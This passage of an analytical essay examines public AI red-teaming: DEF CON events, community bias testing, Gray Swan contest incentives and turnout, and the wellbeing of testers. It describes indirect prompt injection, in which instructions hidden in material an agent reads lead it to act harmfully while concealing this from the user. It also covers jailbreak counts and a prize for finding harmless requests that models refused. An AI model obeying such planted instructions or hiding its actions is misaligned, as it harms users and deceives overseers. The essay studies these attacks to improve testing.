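Recruiting local testers doesn't help much if the validators don't recognise the failures they find. In the first round, testers labelled 407 submissions as stereotypes or bias, but a majority of raters agreed on only three. Some of the 407 were probably weak examples, but Quaye and colleagues suspect that the gap reflects people's different backgrounds. They acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the testers. If so, the validation discarded failures that the challenge needed a broader public to find.

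*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor project in which local people did the checking. The researchers contracted with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. Each university could recruit up to 200 students, with up to 15 teaching staff to supervise them and validate their submissions. The students attended workshops on AI safety, discussed which local symbols a model might misread, and then worked for 12 weeks with daily guidance.

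The students submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs, 17 times as many as in Nibbler's first round. The researchers could identify 524 submitters, though over half of Karnataka's records had no name. The universities received enough to pay each participant and supervisor an average of $120 to $150. For 524 students, that is $2.40 to $3.00 per submission, excluding the supervisors' pay and the researchers' time.

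The universities chose their own incentives. Those in India paid a fixed amount and set weekly quotas, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt and added certificates or internet data. Testers averaged 81 submissions each in Ghana, 57 in Punjab and 28 in Nigeria. Ghana and Nigeria used the same basic pay rule but their results differed most, so something else must have mattered, perhaps the supervisors or how selectively each university recruited. Each contract required 5,000 prompts, which may have made supervisors reluctant to reject borderline ones.

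The students found failures that a rater in California might miss. The Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana, but when asked for an Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery, a model drew a white man operating on a sheep. A student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect and got a picture of a handshake, though by local custom a child would touch the elder's feet.

On broader measures, the project's advantage is less clear. Language-detection software found between 25 and 55 languages in each region's prompts, compared with 21 in Nibbler's. But it makes mistakes on short texts, and it also reported languages, such as Greek and Russian, that few people in these regions speak. Of the students' prompts, 58% referred to a specific culture, as did 74% of Nibbler's. Nibbler's were more often about art, while the students' were spread more evenly across food, places, rituals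 and social life. Rastogi and colleagues also found that a large group of Nibbler prompts, unlike anything the students wrote, came mostly from one submitter. They acknowledge that their own testers were all university students, younger and better educated than others in their regions, and that the English-language materials may have encouraged them to use English.

### Does the public shape anything?

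In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and their observations of three public events. They object mainly that the public can evaluate only systems that companies have already built, and has no direct say in those still in development. For example, a tester can show that a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but isn't asked whether a legal chatbot should exist. They also credit the events with teaching people how to live with these systems and where the systems fail.

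The organisers respond that private testing is worse than public events. The 2023 event's final report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), argues that when laboratories test in private, the people who made a model also decide what counts as a failure. Kennedy and colleagues add that working with a public body helps civil society keep a say in what AI is for, and that these events help small firms that couldn't otherwise afford such testing.

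This answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge that the public is involved too late. At DEF CON in 2023, the organisers wrote the 21 tasks, so testers didn't define the failures either. The image challenges gave testers more freedom, because they could reject the listed harms and describe their own. About 15% of the submissions in the university project included such comments, and the researchers used them to identify harms missing from the standard categories, such as breaches of religious custom. These findings can influence how developers define safety, even if they come too late for the models under test.

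The 2024 event produced a more immediate change. A policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false, and the panel amended the documentation to rule out that use. But the organisers had deliberately written claims for the event that no model could meet, and other Allen Institute documents, which testers didn't see, already excluded legal advice. The amendment therefore corrected the event's documentation more than the institute's policy, and the model stayed the same. McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to help improve later versions of OLMo and its filter.

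Sven Cattell helped run both DEF CON events. In the *Almanack*, under the heading "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", Cattell argues that the public can't properly test a model when its documentation is unclear about what the model is supposed to do. Cattell wants permanent programmes through which anyone can report a flaw, with evidence that it is systematic. Such programmes would also be open to testers who have an idea after the conference has ended.

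### Did they come back?

None of these organisers reports what share of participants returned. Attendance at the DEF CON challenge fell from 2,244 in 2023 to 495 in 2024, but the drop may not reflect lost interest, because the 2024 event asked for written reports, which demand much more than the 50-minute sessions of 2023. It is also unclear how many of the 495 had attended the year before. Nibbler ran further rounds, but aimed the second at new people.

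The ARIA pilot led to a second event, an in-person exercise at a security conference in October 2024, where participants tested office software from four developers. Humane Intelligence and a US government partner chose these testers from the pilot's 30 top scorers. An open event can therefore help organizers find testers for later work, as the CommonsenseQA 2.0 game did. The other 427 or so people who had enrolled in the pilot had no such reason to continue.

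Testers with a good record on Bugcrowd, the bounty platform that handled the 2024 reports, get access to more programmes, which gives them another reason to come back. McGregor and colleagues say this motivated some people to submit. A place on a single event's leaderboard is worth much less once the event is over. Gray Swan runs recurring contests, so testers can use their experience again in later ones.

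What happens to a report may matter as well. In 2024, testers could argue with the panel in person and see the documentation change within the two days. Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, reports that the 2023 results went to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. The organisers released the conversations for research the following year, but the data don't identify the company behind each reply, so a tester who made a model invent a law can't use them to find out whose model it was or whether anyone fixed it.

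## What keeps a standing crowd of testers going as failures get rarer?

An organiser who wants to test each new generation of AI models needs testers to come back every few months, though the models are usually harder to beat each time. Gray Swan has been working on this problem since September 2024. Its Arena is a website where people compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules, with money from AI companies and government bodies. The sponsors want a steady supply of new attacks because real attackers keep adapting, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains. A model may resist every attack in an old collection and still be easy to beat. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

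### Prizes and turnout

Gray Swan (2024) reported 631 participants in its first contest and then opened the Arena as a permanent platform. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the largest contest with published results, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, cover a later one that lasted three weeks. These are the main contests so far:

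| Contest | Prizes | Participants | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | $40,000 | 631 | 100,000 | – |
| March–April 2025 | $171,800 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | over 62,000 |
| November–December 2025 | $100,000 | – | – | – |
| Three-week contest (results March 2026) | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 |
| October–November 2026 | $300,000 | – | – | – |

(A dash means that the accounts named in this section give no figure.)

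Bigger prizes seem to attract more people. The prize money came to about $63 per participant in the first contest and about $86 in each of the other two with known turnout. Amounts this similar are roughly what we would expect if people keep entering until the average share is too small to be worth their time. But three contests with different tasks and lengths are weak evidence. At $86 per participant, the $300,000 contest would draw about 3,500 people.

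The two $40,000 contests are easier to compare. The later one drew about a quarter fewer people, but they averaged 585 attempts each, compared with 158 in the first. The crowd may have become smaller and more committed, or the later contest's more technical tasks may have put off casual visitors.

### Many ways to win

In the 2025 contest, Gray Swan tried to give different kinds of tester something to aim for. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out the prizes:

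| What earned a prize | Total | How the money was divided |
|---|---|---|
| Most successes | $86,000 | Top 40 or 60 in each of the first three weeks, top 100 overall |
| Any success | $45,000 | Equal amount per success, up to a limit |
| First to succeed at all of a week's tasks on one model | $25,800 | $300 each |
| Finding harmless requests that models refused | $10,000 | $500 for each of 20 people |
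| A newcomer's first success | $5,000 | $100 for each of 50 people |

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that co-sponsored the contest, also offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten testers with the most successes. New tasks appeared every Saturday, so someone who joined late could still compete for that week's prizes. AI judges ruled instantly on each claimed success, and testers could appeal to human experts.

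Testers could score on the leaderboards only once per task on each model, so someone who had beaten a weak model at every task had to move on to a stronger one. This may be why the hardest model to beat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, received 110,089 attempts, while the easiest, Llama 3.3 70B, received 76,228. If every success had earned a bonus, testers would have had good reason to stay with the easy model. The pattern reversed in the later $40,000 contest, where the hardest model received about 12,000 attempts and the easiest about 19,600.

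The scoring rule also capped the number of successes a tester could earn. The top five testers all finished with 924, which is 44 tasks multiplied by 21 models, and speed decided their ranking. There were 22 models, two of them added late, so these five had probably beaten nearly every model on every task. Testers who have nothing left to beat have no reason to stay until new tasks arrive.

Only about one participant in 12 won cash, 161 people in all, according to Gray Swan (2025). The top ten in the overall ranking won $53,712 in total, 31% of the pool. The person in fourth place won the most, $9,262, of which only $1,250 was for the overall ranking. So having several kinds of prize helped someone who was not the fastest overall.

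Some of the others may have been owed small amounts, because Gray Swan paid out only when a person's winnings reached $100 and carried smaller sums over to future contests. A tester with $60 in credit has a reason to come back, but one who doesn't want to return may feel cheated.

### What $40,000 bought

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, testers attacked AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as sorting email or editing code. The testers hid instructions in material that an agent would read. An attack succeeded if the agent did something harmful without revealing this in its final reply to the user. Software validated the successes, and for most tasks a program checked what the agent had done while a language model graded the reply. The researchers later reran a sample of the successful attacks on the same models, and many did not work.

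The averages are easy to calculate:

271,588 attempts ÷ 464 participants ≈ 585 attempts each

$40,000 ÷ 464 participants ≈ $86 each

$40,000 ÷ 8,648 successes ≈ $4.63 per success

That is cheap for the sponsors, though the figure excludes the cost of running the platform and the models. It is less attractive to testers, who needed about 31 attempts per success. If each attempt took a minute, they earned just under $9 an hour on average.

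Success rates varied widely between models. Testers succeeded about once in 200 attempts (0.5%) against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and once in 12 (8.5%) against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every success had earned $4.63 and every attempt had taken a minute, someone testing only Opus would have made about $1.40 an hour, and someone testing only Gemini about $24. Testers did not know which model was which, because each tester saw a different set of code names, but after a few dozen attempts they could notice which models were easier to break.

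The rare successes were also the most informative. When the researchers took a sample of the attacks that had beaten Opus and tried them on the other models, between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Because the most informative successes are rare, a flat rate per success pays testers least for the work that the organiser values most.

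An organiser could correct this by dividing the $40,000 prize money equally among the 13 models, which would put about $3,080 on each. Testers beat Opus roughly 60 times, so each success against it would have earned about $51, while each of the 1,670 or so successes against Gemini would have earned less than $2. Per attempt, testers would have made about 26 cents on Opus and 16 cents on Gemini. The reward for each success would rise automatically as a model improved, so the organiser wouldn't have to guess how hard it was to beat. If nobody beat a model, its share could roll over to the next contest and give testers a reason to return.

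### Fifty people did most of the work

The average of 585 attempts describes hardly anyone. Dziemian and colleagues report that the top 50 users, about one in nine, accounted for approximately 88% of the attempts, of the submissions for judging and of the successes. If the same 50 people led on all three measures, the contest looked like this:

| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | about 4,780 | about 79 |
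| Successes per person | about 152 | about 2.5 |
| Success rate | about 3.2% | about 3.2% |
| Prize per person, if shared by successes | about $704 | about $12 |

At a minute per attempt, 4,780 attempts would take 80 hours, the equivalent of two weeks' full-time work in a three-week contest.

The researchers suggest that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Skill must have mattered, but the evidence points at least as much to persistence, because the heavy testers had the same success rate per attempt as everyone else and made 60 times as many attempts. An organiser who looked only at the number of successes could easily mistake that persistence for skill. The heavy testers may still have been more skilled if they spent more of their time on the harder models, and the paper's 88% is approximate.

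An average also doesn't show how much depends on a few individuals. Seven typical members of the top 50 produced about 12% of the contest's successes, as many as all 414 participants outside the top 50 combined. CommonsenseQA 2.0 depended just as much on a small group of players.

The others also had different experiences depending on which model they chose. A tester who made 79 attempts against Opus had about a 67% chance of never succeeding:

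0.995^79 ≈ 0.67

The same tester would almost certainly have beaten Gemini at least once, and six or seven times on average. A contest with several models therefore gives newcomers early wins, as Gandalf's easy levels do, and these wins are real failures of current models. This works only if the contest includes a weak model and newcomers find it before they give up.

### Did the failures run out?

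*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that there was no sign of a plateau in its contest. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so an attempt late in the contest was about as likely to succeed as an early one.

That is encouraging for anyone thinking of staying on, but it doesn't show that testers kept finding new weaknesses. They could make small changes to an attack that worked and reuse it on other tasks and models. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, 63 were near-copies of one another from a single person, and together they worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. The researchers removed exact duplicates from their counts but not near-copies. For several models, successes came faster for a while, possibly because somebody had found an effective approach and applied it widely.

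New tasks also arrived partway through, which would have given testers fresh easy targets. Testers who were doing badly may have left, too. If beginners with a 1% success rate drop out while experts with a 4% rate carry on, the overall rate can hold steady or even rise although the work is no easier for anyone.

A constant rate over three weeks is also weak evidence of what happens when developers release better models. The overall success rate was 3.4% in the spring 2025 contest and 3.2% in this one, but the tasks and most of the models had changed. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives clearer evidence that failures are getting rarer for some developers. FAR.AI, a non-profit, made 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, some using random combinations of known techniques and others guided by experts. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak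 if the attack worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as cybersecurity. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A universal jailbreak is harder to achieve than a single success in the Arena, so testers might still occasionally beat the two strongest models. But if a contest included all four models and paid a flat rate per success, nearly all the money would go to people testing the two weaker ones.

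### Is the pool of testers shrinking?

*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, thinks fewer people are now able and willing to test leading models. He said that in 2024 clever testers could usually beat even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. The top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Since then, the models have become more robust and the contests have moved from chatbots to agents, which take much more technical knowledge to test.

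Fredrikson put the Arena's community at about 15,000 people, measured by participation in its Discord channel. The number had not fallen, but he said "it definitely would be shrinking" if Gray Swan had not worked hard to keep people engaged.

Membership of a chat channel is a weak measure of testing. People can join out of curiosity, never test anything and remain members for years, so the total can grow while the number of active testers falls. Gray Swan's headcounts also vary widely. In October 2025, Gray Swan put the Arena's community at more than 6,600. By November 2026, it claimed more than 23,000 "and growing" on a sales page, *Test Safety at Scale*, only weeks after Fredrikson's figure of 15,000. The company may be counting registered accounts in one place and chat members in another. The $40,000 contest had 464 participants, about 7% of the smallest of these figures.

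Fredrikson also has a commercial interest in saying that good testers are scarce. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that Gray Swan uses Arena data to train two of its products, one that attacks AI systems automatically and one that blocks harmful output. If good testers are scarce, Gray Swan's existing crowd makes it more valuable to customers. Fredrikson was also launching a redesigned Arena that day, and a shortage of testers helps justify a site that trains new ones. But a company that advertises a growing network has little to gain from admitting that it would otherwise shrink. The fall from 631 to 464 participants for the same prize money also fits his account, though a single comparison can't establish a trend.

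Turnout in the $300,000 contest would be a better test. If far fewer than 3,500 people took part despite the publicity, that would suggest that the supply of able testers now limits participation more than the money does.

Testers may also care how the data is used. Those in the spring 2025 contest were told in the rules that Gray Swan did not train its own defences on their attacks and that they were helping AI developers and the UK institute. The policy may have changed by the time Forbes wrote about the company in May 2026, or the promise may have covered only that contest. People who test for the public good might be less willing to do it for a company's product, so an organiser should tell them clearly how it will use their work.

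### What Gray Swan has tried

Since June 2025, Gray Swan has run weekly challenges between the big contests. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* promises four new tasks every Wednesday, which people can try on up to 24 models. Each success earns ten points towards a global ranking, and a public profile shows a tester's achievements. There is no prize money. Testers can also build streaks by taking part every week, which may bring people back. But if making one attempt is enough to continue a streak, a careless attempt will do, and an organiser who judged the scheme by the length of streaks would overestimate how much testing it produced.

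The redesigned Arena gives beginners easier challenges, which stay open between major contests, and certificates they can show employers. Fredrikson believes an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Because 50 people did so much of the work, finding new heavy testers is worth some expense. Suppose newcomers who get the $100 first-success prize are as likely as other participants to become heavy testers, or about one in nine. The $5,000 for 50 newcomers would then yield five or six heavy testers, at about $900 each. But some of them would have stayed without the prize. It also goes only to people who have already succeeded, so it doesn't help a beginner who fails 79 times and leaves.

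Gray Swan also offers vetted testers a route to paid private work, in which they sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards. By June 2025, it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from among the Arena's participants (Gray Swan, 2025). It has also claimed to have connected "dozens" of people to contracts and jobs. Even 50 such jobs would be fewer than one for every 100 of the 6,600 members the Arena had in 2025, so the prospect probably motivates people near the top of the rankings most. The public contests may also lose some of their best testers, if those who get private work no longer have time to compete.

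The rules on automation have loosened as the tasks have become more technical. In spring 2025, contestants had to write every attack by hand, without automation tools. The weekly challenges let testers use AI tools to help write messages, but a person must send each one. In Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, the $100,000 contest of late 2025, testers could direct AI agents to do part of the work. The current rules require a human to direct each agent, and Gray Swan bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that misbehaves.

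Letting agents do the repetitive work could make long runs of failure easier to bear, since people wouldn't have to type hundreds of failed attempts themselves. The human-driver rule stops anyone from leaving a program to compete unattended. But when agents make many of the attempts, the figure of 585 attempts per participant no longer shows how hard people are trying, and testers without good tools may feel they can't keep up.

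None of these measures has been tested in a controlled comparison. The 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues gives some indirect support for releasing new tasks regularly, since regular updates to the model seemed to keep testers inventive. In its accounts, Gray Swan describes the streaks, certificates and beginner challenges it offers, but not how many more people came back.

### Who comes back?

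The lists of prizewinners give a rough indication of whether testers return. By October 2025, the Arena had paid out about $350,000, nearly a third of it to 15 people. Those 15 included eight of the top ten from the spring 2025 contest. Comparing the two lists suggests that six of the eight, and so most of the top ten, had also won between about $670 and $5,000 in other contests, while the other two had won less than $250 elsewhere. But some of those winnings may have come before the spring contest, and people who win prizes have the most reason to return. The lists don't cover the 11 in 12 testers who won no cash.

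One regular, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, told Forbes that he began because it was funny to watch the models fail. In almost a year he entered more than 1,000 challenges and earned $10,000, which Forbes notes is not much for a well-paid engineer. He also came to see the work as important. His story suggests that people can start for one reason and continue for another, but a journalist writing about the Arena was unlikely to interview someone who had tried it once and left.

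Even a proper return rate could mislead if it counted everybody equally. Take the 50 heavy testers and 414 others again, and suppose that those who return to the next contest work as hard as before:

| | Heavy testers who return | Others who return | People retained | Attempts retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest A | 50% | 80% | 77% | 54% |
| Contest B | 90% | 20% | 28% | 82% |

Contest A would look much better on the share of people who came back, but Contest B keeps far more of the testing. An organiser should therefore report both the share of people who came back and the share of earlier attempts those people made. Contest B still has a problem, because it will have few experienced testers to replace its most active ones when they leave.

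Other projects that rely on volunteers or prizes may not be a good guide to what keeps these testers going. In many citizen-science projects, a volunteer sorts photographs of animals or galaxies and completes something useful every minute, so return rates there don't measure how people react to failing 97 times in 100. Hunting for software flaws is more similar, because it also involves long searches that may earn nothing. But a bounty hunter who finds one company's software too secure can use the same skills on another company's, and may find a flaw there. The Arena offers some of the same freedom by putting many models in one contest, but if every leading model became as hard to beat as the strongest ones, testers would have no easier model to switch to.

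## How can the work be made less of a burden on testers?

Testers may also give up because the work upsets or exhausts them. A tester who tries to get racist abuse out of an AI system has to read it when the attempt succeeds, and more skilled testers see worse material. Testers who look for wrong answers about train times, by contrast, have little to be upset about.

Like the content moderators who remove such material from social media, testers have to look at it, but they also help to make it. A tester might study how white supremacists talk, write to the model in their language, record its reply, judge how harmful it is and start again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* calls this "interactional labor". Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, quote one tester's motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They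 warn that this work can cause moral injury, the distress people feel after acting against their own moral code.

### How much harm have researchers measured?

Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on how the work affects testers, so the case that it harms them rests largely on analogy. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites studies in which US veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, after allowing for how much combat they had seen. Testers know they are harming nobody, so a closer comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Even when the learner communicated only by text, participants showed physical signs of stress, though weaker ones than when they could see and hear her. Knowing that the victim isn't real therefore doesn't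 prevent stress at the time, but the experiment can't show whether years of testing cause lasting harm.

*I've Seen Enough* (2025) gives firmer evidence about moderators. It used clinical interviews and compared moderators with technical support and data-labelling staff, but its warning about red teaming is again an analogy with moderation.

In the summer of 2023, *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems. On average, they rated their sleep between fair and good and rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts. Those who spent more unbroken hours a day with harmful material slept worse (a correlation of 0.43). However, only nine of the 67 were testers, and they spent a median of 15 hours a week on such material, while most of the group spent 30 to 40. Two respondents described guilt and intrusive thoughts outside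 work, and the researchers found that success at red teaming could make people feel worse about themselves.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured testers directly. The researchers recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many employers and others look down on. The testers spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots such as ChatGPT express that prejudice and, by their own ratings, succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

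Testers' distress rose by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which psychologists count as a large effect, and their negative feelings rose almost as much. Afterwards, testers also thought that others valued their group less, though their self-esteem did not clearly change. Five of the 20 testers reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

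The study had no comparison group, so some of the rise may have come from tiredness or thinking about a painful subject for 45 minutes. These testers were also testing for prejudice against themselves, which is probably harder than testing for insults aimed at strangers. On the other hand, the researchers had already excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.

Even so, 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. Many felt they were protecting people like themselves. An organiser who looked only at whether testers wanted to continue would have missed the distress, so high retention is not evidence that the work is harmless.

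### Which protections are worth having?

Organisers have offered warnings, breaks, the right to opt out and a choice of topics. Kim and colleagues went further by having trained staff watch for distress, giving full pay to anyone who stopped early, and providing a breathing exercise, a debriefing and contacts for free counselling. Testing took 45 minutes of a session lasting two hours or more, although research interviews took some of the remaining time. The researchers measured distress before the breathing exercise, so their figures don't cover its effect.

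Letting testers choose their topics is easy, but it may leave the worst subjects without enough testers. It also doesn't resolve a conflict described by one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees: a team needs people who have experienced a prejudice themselves, but repeated exposure to it may hurt them most.

Long unbroken exposure is linked to poor sleep, which gives some support for breaks and limits on hours, though the link may exist only because people in the most stressful jobs have longer shifts. *When Testing AI Tests Us* suggests a rule used by war photographers, who treat disturbing images like radiation and keep track of their exposure. It also suggests giving each tester a mix of projects.

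The evidence for peer support comes from moderators. In one study cited in the paper, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, and so were those who had mental health services available. Using the services made no significant difference, but counselling may still help, since the people who seek it may be the most distressed to begin with. Some moderators avoided counsellors for fear of traumatising them or of having their employer find out.

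Everyone Zhang and colleagues surveyed had access to professional support, but only 72% used it, including five of the nine testers. Gillespie and colleagues therefore object to citing the lack of visits to on-call therapists as evidence that the DEF CON event was safe. A volunteer with 50 minutes at a keyboard is unlikely to spend any of that time with a therapist, even if upset.

Actors have routines for leaving a role behind, such as thinking of the character as a separate person. Testers could do the same, or use a separate account for testing. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, watched 11 industry practitioners write descriptions of imaginary users and test a model from those users' point of view. The practitioners were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote as "I" than when they described somebody else. Distance from the role may make the work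 easier to bear, but it may also lead testers to produce more harmful material.

### Contracts, secrecy and credit

Many testers work on short projects and get no health insurance from the companies they test for. Gillespie and colleagues describe a shift towards outside vendors, often overseas, whose workers have less job security and legal protection. They also note that some outside experts receive software credits, job opportunities or prestige instead of money. A researcher may be happy with that, but a freelancer needs money for expenses such as therapy.

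The people with the least support have been studied the least. Zhang and colleagues recruited through companies, and 78% of those who answered were full-time employees. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out that research on how organisations can support such workers has focused on full-time moderators with relatively formal contracts. Companies often test in confidential settings, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that this makes the work hard for outsiders to observe.

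*Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. Most of their companies provided no formal psychological support. One team consisted of four part-time interns, and in a government project six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. One woman said that managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

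Some managers did not want testers to succeed. On the fifth day of one exercise, a boss hinted that the defenders should win because it would save trouble later. Another team exposed a serious flaw, and its leaders then ordered it to stop its attacks. These accounts come from a few people and can't show how common the problem is. But a bonus or a counsellor will do little to help testers whose employer would prefer them to find nothing. Bringing testers in earlier would help, since most of those interviewed started only after the product was built, when fixing a flaw costs more.

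Secrecy agreements add to the strain by making it risky to complain or to discuss the work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* suggests that such agreements may not cover how the work feels, in which case testers from different companies could support one another without revealing any flaws they have found. An organiser could remove the doubt by stating in the contract that testers may talk about how the work affects them. The paper also proposes an association modelled on the American actors' union, whose members can qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days. Under a similar scheme, testers could combine short contracts with several companies to qualify for insurance that no single contract provides.

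Moderators felt better about their work when they learned that it had helped someone, but they rarely heard when it had. Companies could tell testers which safety features resulted from their reports, even when secrecy prevents public credit.

### Can an assistant take on some of the effort?

Inventing attempts is tiring even when the subject is harmless. Kim and colleagues' testers rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, though their subject was upsetting. Giving testers ideas to start from is one way to reduce the effort.

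In their 2021 experiments, Bartolo and colleagues gave question writers a language model as an assistant. It suggested questions about a passage, which the writers could accept, edit or ignore. The researchers randomly assigned writers to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 validated questions for each version. Some assistants were trained on ordinary questions, some on questions that people had written to fool earlier models, and some on both. The assistants also differed in which suggestions they showed first: the most typical questions, those the tested model answered worst, or those it answered with the least confidence. Some also suggested answers.

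These are four of the versions in which writers earned a bonus for fooling the model. All three assistants in the table had learned from questions written to fool earlier models.

| Help given | Median time per question | Validated failures | Time per validated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 seconds | 1.86% | 4,863 seconds |
| Questions the model was least sure about | 72.1 seconds | 5.20% | 1,776 seconds |
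| Questions the model answered worst | 63.9 seconds | 6.30% | 1,262 seconds |
| Questions the model answered worst, with suggested answers | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 668 seconds |

Of the nine assistants that suggested only questions, six slowed writers down, four of them by less than three seconds. All nine still reduced the time per validated failure, because the questions fooled the model more often. The six that also suggested answers reduced both writing time and time per validated failure. With the best of them, a validated failure took 11 minutes instead of 81. At 50 cents per failure, that would raise a tester's bonuses from 37 cents an hour to about $2.70.

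Much of the gain seems to have come from the assistant's choice of questions rather than from the writers trying harder. In another version, people wrote ordinary questions with no bonus for fooling the model, but the assistant showed them questions that the model answered badly. The validated failure rate was 4.02%, more than twice the rate for people who tried to fool the model unaided.

The failures may also have been less informative. Bartolo and colleagues trained a new model on each version's questions and tested it on questions from other sources. The model trained on questions from the fastest version scored 55.2, while the one trained on questions that people had written unaided to fool a model scored 58.8. The experiment measured time but not mental effort, so it's unclear whether the work felt easier. Checking a machine's suggestions for hours could be less tiring than inventing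 questions, but it could also be more boring.

Deng and colleagues' newer tool rewrites a tester's prompt from the point of view of an imaginary user. Practitioners said its suggestions led them in directions they wouldn't have thought of, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. That is encouraging for testers who have run out of ideas. The study is a poor guide to how fast testers would work with the tool, though, because participants talked through their thoughts as they worked.

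Ready-made prompts can reduce testers' guilt as well as their effort. A tester who worked from a prepared list told Zhang and colleagues that it was reassuring to think "okay, I didn't come up with this". Testers still have to read the replies, though, and a fixed list will miss anything its writers didn't think of.

### Can automated testers take over?

A program doesn't get upset or bored, and it can keep trying after hundreds of failures. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares people who used programs with people who worked by hand on Crucible, a website of security puzzles about language models. It covers 1,674 users, 30 puzzles and 214,271 attempts, just under 2% of which succeeded.

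| How a user tackled a puzzle | Share who solved it |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| With a program at some point | 69.5% |
| – program only | 76.9% |
| – program and by hand | 63.1% |

Automation also had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 puzzles, so its lead doesn't come only from which puzzles people chose. But users chose their own methods, and those able to write an attack program were probably more skilled. Persistence also affects the comparison, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. The researchers first labelled every session of ten or fewer attempts as manual, so someone who gave up after three tries counted as a failure of manual testing. Some users of mixed methods may have turned to a program only after failing by hand, so their lower rate doesn't show that human involvement reduced success.

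Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones. Mulla and colleagues point out that nobody bothers to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a few minutes. They recommend that people find promising ideas and let programs try the variations. One program succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. Gray Swan's Arena now allows a similar division of labour, as long as a person directs each agent.

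Success rates per attempt are a poor way to choose between people and programs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that beginners lower the average human success rate in open contests, and that the cost of an attempt differs greatly between people and programs. A program that succeeds once in 1,000 cheap attempts may be better value than a person who succeeds once in 30. But if the program's successes are all variations on one weakness, they mostly add to the organiser's validation work.

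Automated testing programs have often covered only the kinds of harm and styles of attack that someone listed beforehand. Deng and colleagues added imaginary users to one such program and raised its success rate without making its prompts less varied, though they accept that imaginary users only approximate real ones. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a program that did best when it combined methods devised by people with methods it proposed itself. Its own methods alone did slightly better than the human ones alone, so people no longer have to supply every idea.

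Practitioners were more doubtful about automated tools. Of 15 testers interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 had high hopes for the tools but did not rely on them, and some called them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Models have improved much since then, so the complaints about accuracy may be out of date. One tester had already used ChatGPT to rewrite false news stories into many versions, and the rest of the team adopted the method.

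People are still most useful where a failure is hard to recognise without local or personal knowledge. One of Kim and colleagues' testers, a private tutor, had heard from older students that parents in some districts wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and based a test on this. A program could produce thousands of variations on that test, but somebody had to know about the prejudice and recognise it in a polite reply. People also have to decide what counts as harm when the rule is unclear.

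The work left to people after automation is often the most upsetting. *Locating Risk* (2025) reports that as companies automate routine labelling, the remaining human tasks increasingly involve hate speech, trauma and simulated harmful behaviour. Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will also make the remaining testers less visible and draw money away from their care. Organisers who automate the easier testing should therefore expect each remaining hour of human testing to be harder, and plan for shorter shifts and more support per tester.
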